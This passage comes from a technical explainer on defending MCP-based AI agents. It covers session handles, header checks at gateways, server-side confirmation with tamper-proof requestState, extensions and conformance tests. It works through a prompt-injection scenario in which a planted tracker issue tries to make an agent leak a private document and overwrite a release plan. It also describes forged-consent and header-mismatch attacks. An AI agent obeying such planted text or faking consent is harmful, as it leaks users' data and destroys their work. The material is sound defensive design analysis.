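The change to tool lists also helps a host review a combination of tools before work starts. Previously, an agent could connect to a database and then find new tools for querying it. Now the server has to list those tools from the beginning. The host still has to pin the definitions it approved, because an update can change the list and a malicious server can ignore the rule.

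#### Can a handle become a stolen credential?

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri say the redesign ends the theft of protocol sessions. They work at Akamai, which sells security products for such systems. They warn that an attacker could take over another user's work if a server issues predictable identifiers or trusts whatever a client returns. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that handles appear in the conversation, where planted text could expose a handle or insert a different one.

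Alexander replies that a handle should work like the address of an online document, which many people may see but only permitted users can open. The server should check the handle together with the caller's identity on every call. A server without a login can check only that the caller has the handle, so the handle should be long, random and short-lived. Alexander also points out that session identifiers had the same weakness. MCP's official Python kit accepted one without checking that the same user had created it.

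This answers the concern about strangers if developers write the check. It doesn't help if planted text makes the employee's agent misuse the employee's own handle, because the handle and the identity are both correct. Sessions didn't protect against that either. The strongest form of the criticism is therefore that some developers will forget a check they now have to write themselves.

### What a gateway can learn from headers

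A header is a labelled field that comes before the body of a web request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to put the kind of request in one header and, for a tool call, the tool's name in another. A server's developer can also mark simple arguments, such as a number or a short text, for the client to copy into headers. A gateway can then route, limit and count calls without reading the body, as InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) explains.

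*A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a limit of ten database queries per customer per minute. The employee's company could have its gateway refuse every call to the reply tool. If the tracker server marked the issue number for copying, the gateway could instead allow replies only to issue 12.

The server carries out what the body says, so if the header named a harmless tool and the body named another, the gateway could let through a call it was meant to block. A server that reads the body must therefore reject any request in which the two differ. Servers on older revisions don't make this comparison, so the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the headers advises gateways to reject requests that use those revisions when a policy depends on headers. Prompt injection alone shouldn't cause a mismatch, because the client, not the model, fills in the headers.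 An attacker would need to control the client or something between it and the server.

The maintainers' advice on relying on headers isn't entirely consistent. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), says gateways can "authorize on headers directly". But the proposal forbids gateways and servers from trusting header values for security-sensitive decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced the arguments those values come from. A company can follow both if its gateway uses headers only to refuse calls and the server still checks the user's rights before granting anything.

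The hardest case is telling a helpful reply from a leak, and headers don't help with it. The gateway would need the reply's text, and copying that text into a header would expose it to every proxy and logging system along the way. A network gateway also misses calls to local servers that use stdio, since those calls never cross the network.

Without session identifiers, a gateway also has one less way to tell which calls belong together, which makes the lethal trifecta harder to detect. A gateway can group calls by user, but one user may run several agents. It can also use the tracing labels that the new revision standardises, if the client sends them. The loss is limited, because a ChatGPT session that lasted for one call couldn't link that call to any other.

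### How a server can pause a call and ask

If the agent tries to overwrite the company's release plan, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) would let the document server request the employee's confirmation first.

1. The client sends the call to write the document. The server finds that a document with that name already exists.
2. The server returns a question, such as "Replace the release plan?", together with a block of data called `requestState`, which records how far it got. The original request is now over.
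3. The client shows the employee the question. It then sends the whole call again with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
4. The server checks both, and either writes the document or refuses.

No connection stays open while the employee thinks, and a different copy of the server can finish the job. Previously, the server had to keep the original request open while it waited, which was difficult for services that run many interchangeable copies of a server.

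This makes it practical to ask for confirmation only at consequential steps, because the server can check facts that a host can't determine from a tool's name, such as whether a document already exists. For the employee's summary, the agent could read 40 issues and create a new document without confirmation, which would be required only if it tried to replace an existing document.

#### Protecting the answer

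The client holds `requestState` during the pause, so the server must treat it as something an attacker may have changed. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how a malicious client can alter unprotected state to indicate that the user has already agreed, and can also change which files the server will delete. When the state affects access or what the server does, the specification requires a cryptographic check that reveals any change.

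Servers SHOULD also tie the data to the user, an expiry time and the important arguments of the original call. The client sends the arguments again when it repeats the call, so without this check a user could agree to delete three files and the repeated call could name different ones. Even protected data can be used twice before it expires, so a server that needs an approval to work only once has to keep its own record.

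Before the final release, Zavodchik and colleagues objected that the specification called for developers to verify this data without setting a standard way to do it. The final text names suitable techniques and lists what to include, but each server's developers still choose the format, manage the keys and decide how long an approval lasts. A short expiry limits misuse, but if the agent is running unattended, a question asked overnight may expire before anyone answers it, and the agent then has to start the call again.

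The server also has to rely on the host to show the question to a person. The server isn't allowed to send such a question to a client that hasn't declared support for them, and Körbächer recommends that the server refuse destructive calls from that client. The tracker server could send a question before every reply, but it can't identify which replies contain private text, so the employee answering 40 issues would get 40 questions.

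#### The pause in Agent2Agent

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents can pass work to one another, the agent that receives a task keeps it under an identifier. If that agent needs more information, it pauses the task by changing its state to "input-required", and the requesting agent continues by sending a message with the same identifier. This suits long waits, because the work stays with the agent doing it, but that agent has to store every unfinished task. In an ordinary MCP call, the client can carry the saved state instead.

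MCP's optional Tasks extension is closer to A2A. The server returns a handle for a long-running job, and the client uses it to check progress and supply input. In A2A too, a program may supply the input, so an input-required state doesn't guarantee that a person will decide.

### Required rules, extensions and tests

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can require a safeguard or offer it as an extension. A requirement is more useful if someone can detect when a developer ignores it. Under an MCP testing policy, a proposal that changes observable behaviour can't become final until the conformance suite, a public collection of automated tests, covers it. A file must list each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, with either its test or the reason it isn't tested. The July 2026 revision was the first release under this policy, according to Carleton (2026).

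The suite can easily test the header rule by sending a server a request whose header and body disagree and checking whether the server rejects it. It can't test whether hosts follow a rule that a person MUST approve each call, because nothing in the messages shows who approved a call. The policy exempts requirements of this kind, which concern how a client displays things or works internally. The maintainers could still write such a rule, and customers could hold vendors to it.

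Passing the tests also guarantees less than it seems to. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* applies them to the official software kits that developers build on. Kits in the top tier must pass every applicable test, those in the second tier must pass 80%, and the third tier has no minimum. Since the pass rate counts all tests equally, a kit could fail a security test and stay in the second tier. A product can also misuse a kit that passes every test. Carleton's September talk introduced hosted tests for clients and servers already in use, which should help with the parts of a product that communicate through MCP.

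The advantage of extensions is compatibility. They take effect only if both sides declare support, so "Nothing breaks when one side hasn't opted in" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This works well for added features but less well for protections, because a malicious server can decline to opt in. A careful server must choose between refusing clients that lack the extension and serving them without it.

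Extensions can also divide developers. None of the kit tiers requires support for extensions. Arcade.dev expects rival companies to publish different extensions for the same purpose, each with several versions, so that developers have to support them all. Its example is hypothetical, and it sells a gateway that handles such differences. But support is somewhat uneven, as a Model Context Protocol list of client support shows that most implementations of the Events extension still follow a draft.

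An extension may also add risks. MCP Apps lets a server show interactive panels inside the host. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker's stored content could run in such a panel and display a fake request for sensitive information. The host isolates the panel and puts its tool calls through the same consent process as other calls, but neither measure stops a user from typing a password into the panel.

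Required rules are also adopted unevenly. Version 2 of the official TypeScript kit keeps using the older protocol unless a developer opts in, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, so companies will run old and new servers side by side. The maintainers now wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it, which protects working products but keeps weaker features available for longer.

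A required rule seems better for safeguards such as the header comparison, where one program relies on another and a test can reveal a failure. Extensions are suitable where a missing extension causes an action to be refused rather than allowed unchecked. A company that needs protection now can't wait for either, so it has to put its most important limits in a host, gateway or access token that it controls.

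### The four tools under each defence

In this comparison, the employee's summary goes into a new private document. The planted issue is meant to make the agent read another private document, post its text on the tracker and overwrite the release plan. Each row assumes the company uses only the defence in that row. None of the defences reliably keeps a false statement out of the summary.

| Defence | What runs | What is blocked | What reaches the user | Who must do the work |
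|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming every call | Whatever the employee approves | Whatever the employee refuses | 41 questions, plus one for each call the planted issue causes | The employee |
| Tool annotations, with Codex's rule | All reading, including private documents | Nothing, unless the employee refuses | Questions about each document write and each reply | Server developers, who must describe their tools honestly |
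| Narrow access tokens | Reading issues and writing any document, including the release plan | Reading private documents and posting replies | Consent when connecting, and any request for more access | Server developers, who define the scopes, and whoever grants them |
| Permission rules for the task | Reading issues and writing the named document | Every other call | Requests to widen the rules | The model that drafts the rules, and whoever approves changes |
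| Information flow control, with a plan made before reading | The planned steps | Calls outside the plan or against the label rules | Nothing for this task | Host developers, and whoever labels the data and writes the policies |
| Automatic reviewer | Whatever the reviewer allows, including any harmful call it misses | Probably the public reply, which doesn't fit the request | A question after repeated blocks, if someone is present | The host's vendor |
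| Sandboxed commands and local servers | All four tools, including the leaking reply | Connections to addresses outside the permitted list | Requests to reach new addresses | Host developers and the company's administrators |
| A question from the document server before overwriting | All reading, the new summary and the leaking reply | Overwriting the release plan, unless the employee agrees | One question if the agent tries to overwrite the plan | The document server's developers, with a client that supports questions |
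| A gateway that denies the reply tool | All reading and all document writes | Every reply, including helpful ones in other tasks | Nothing | The company's platform team |
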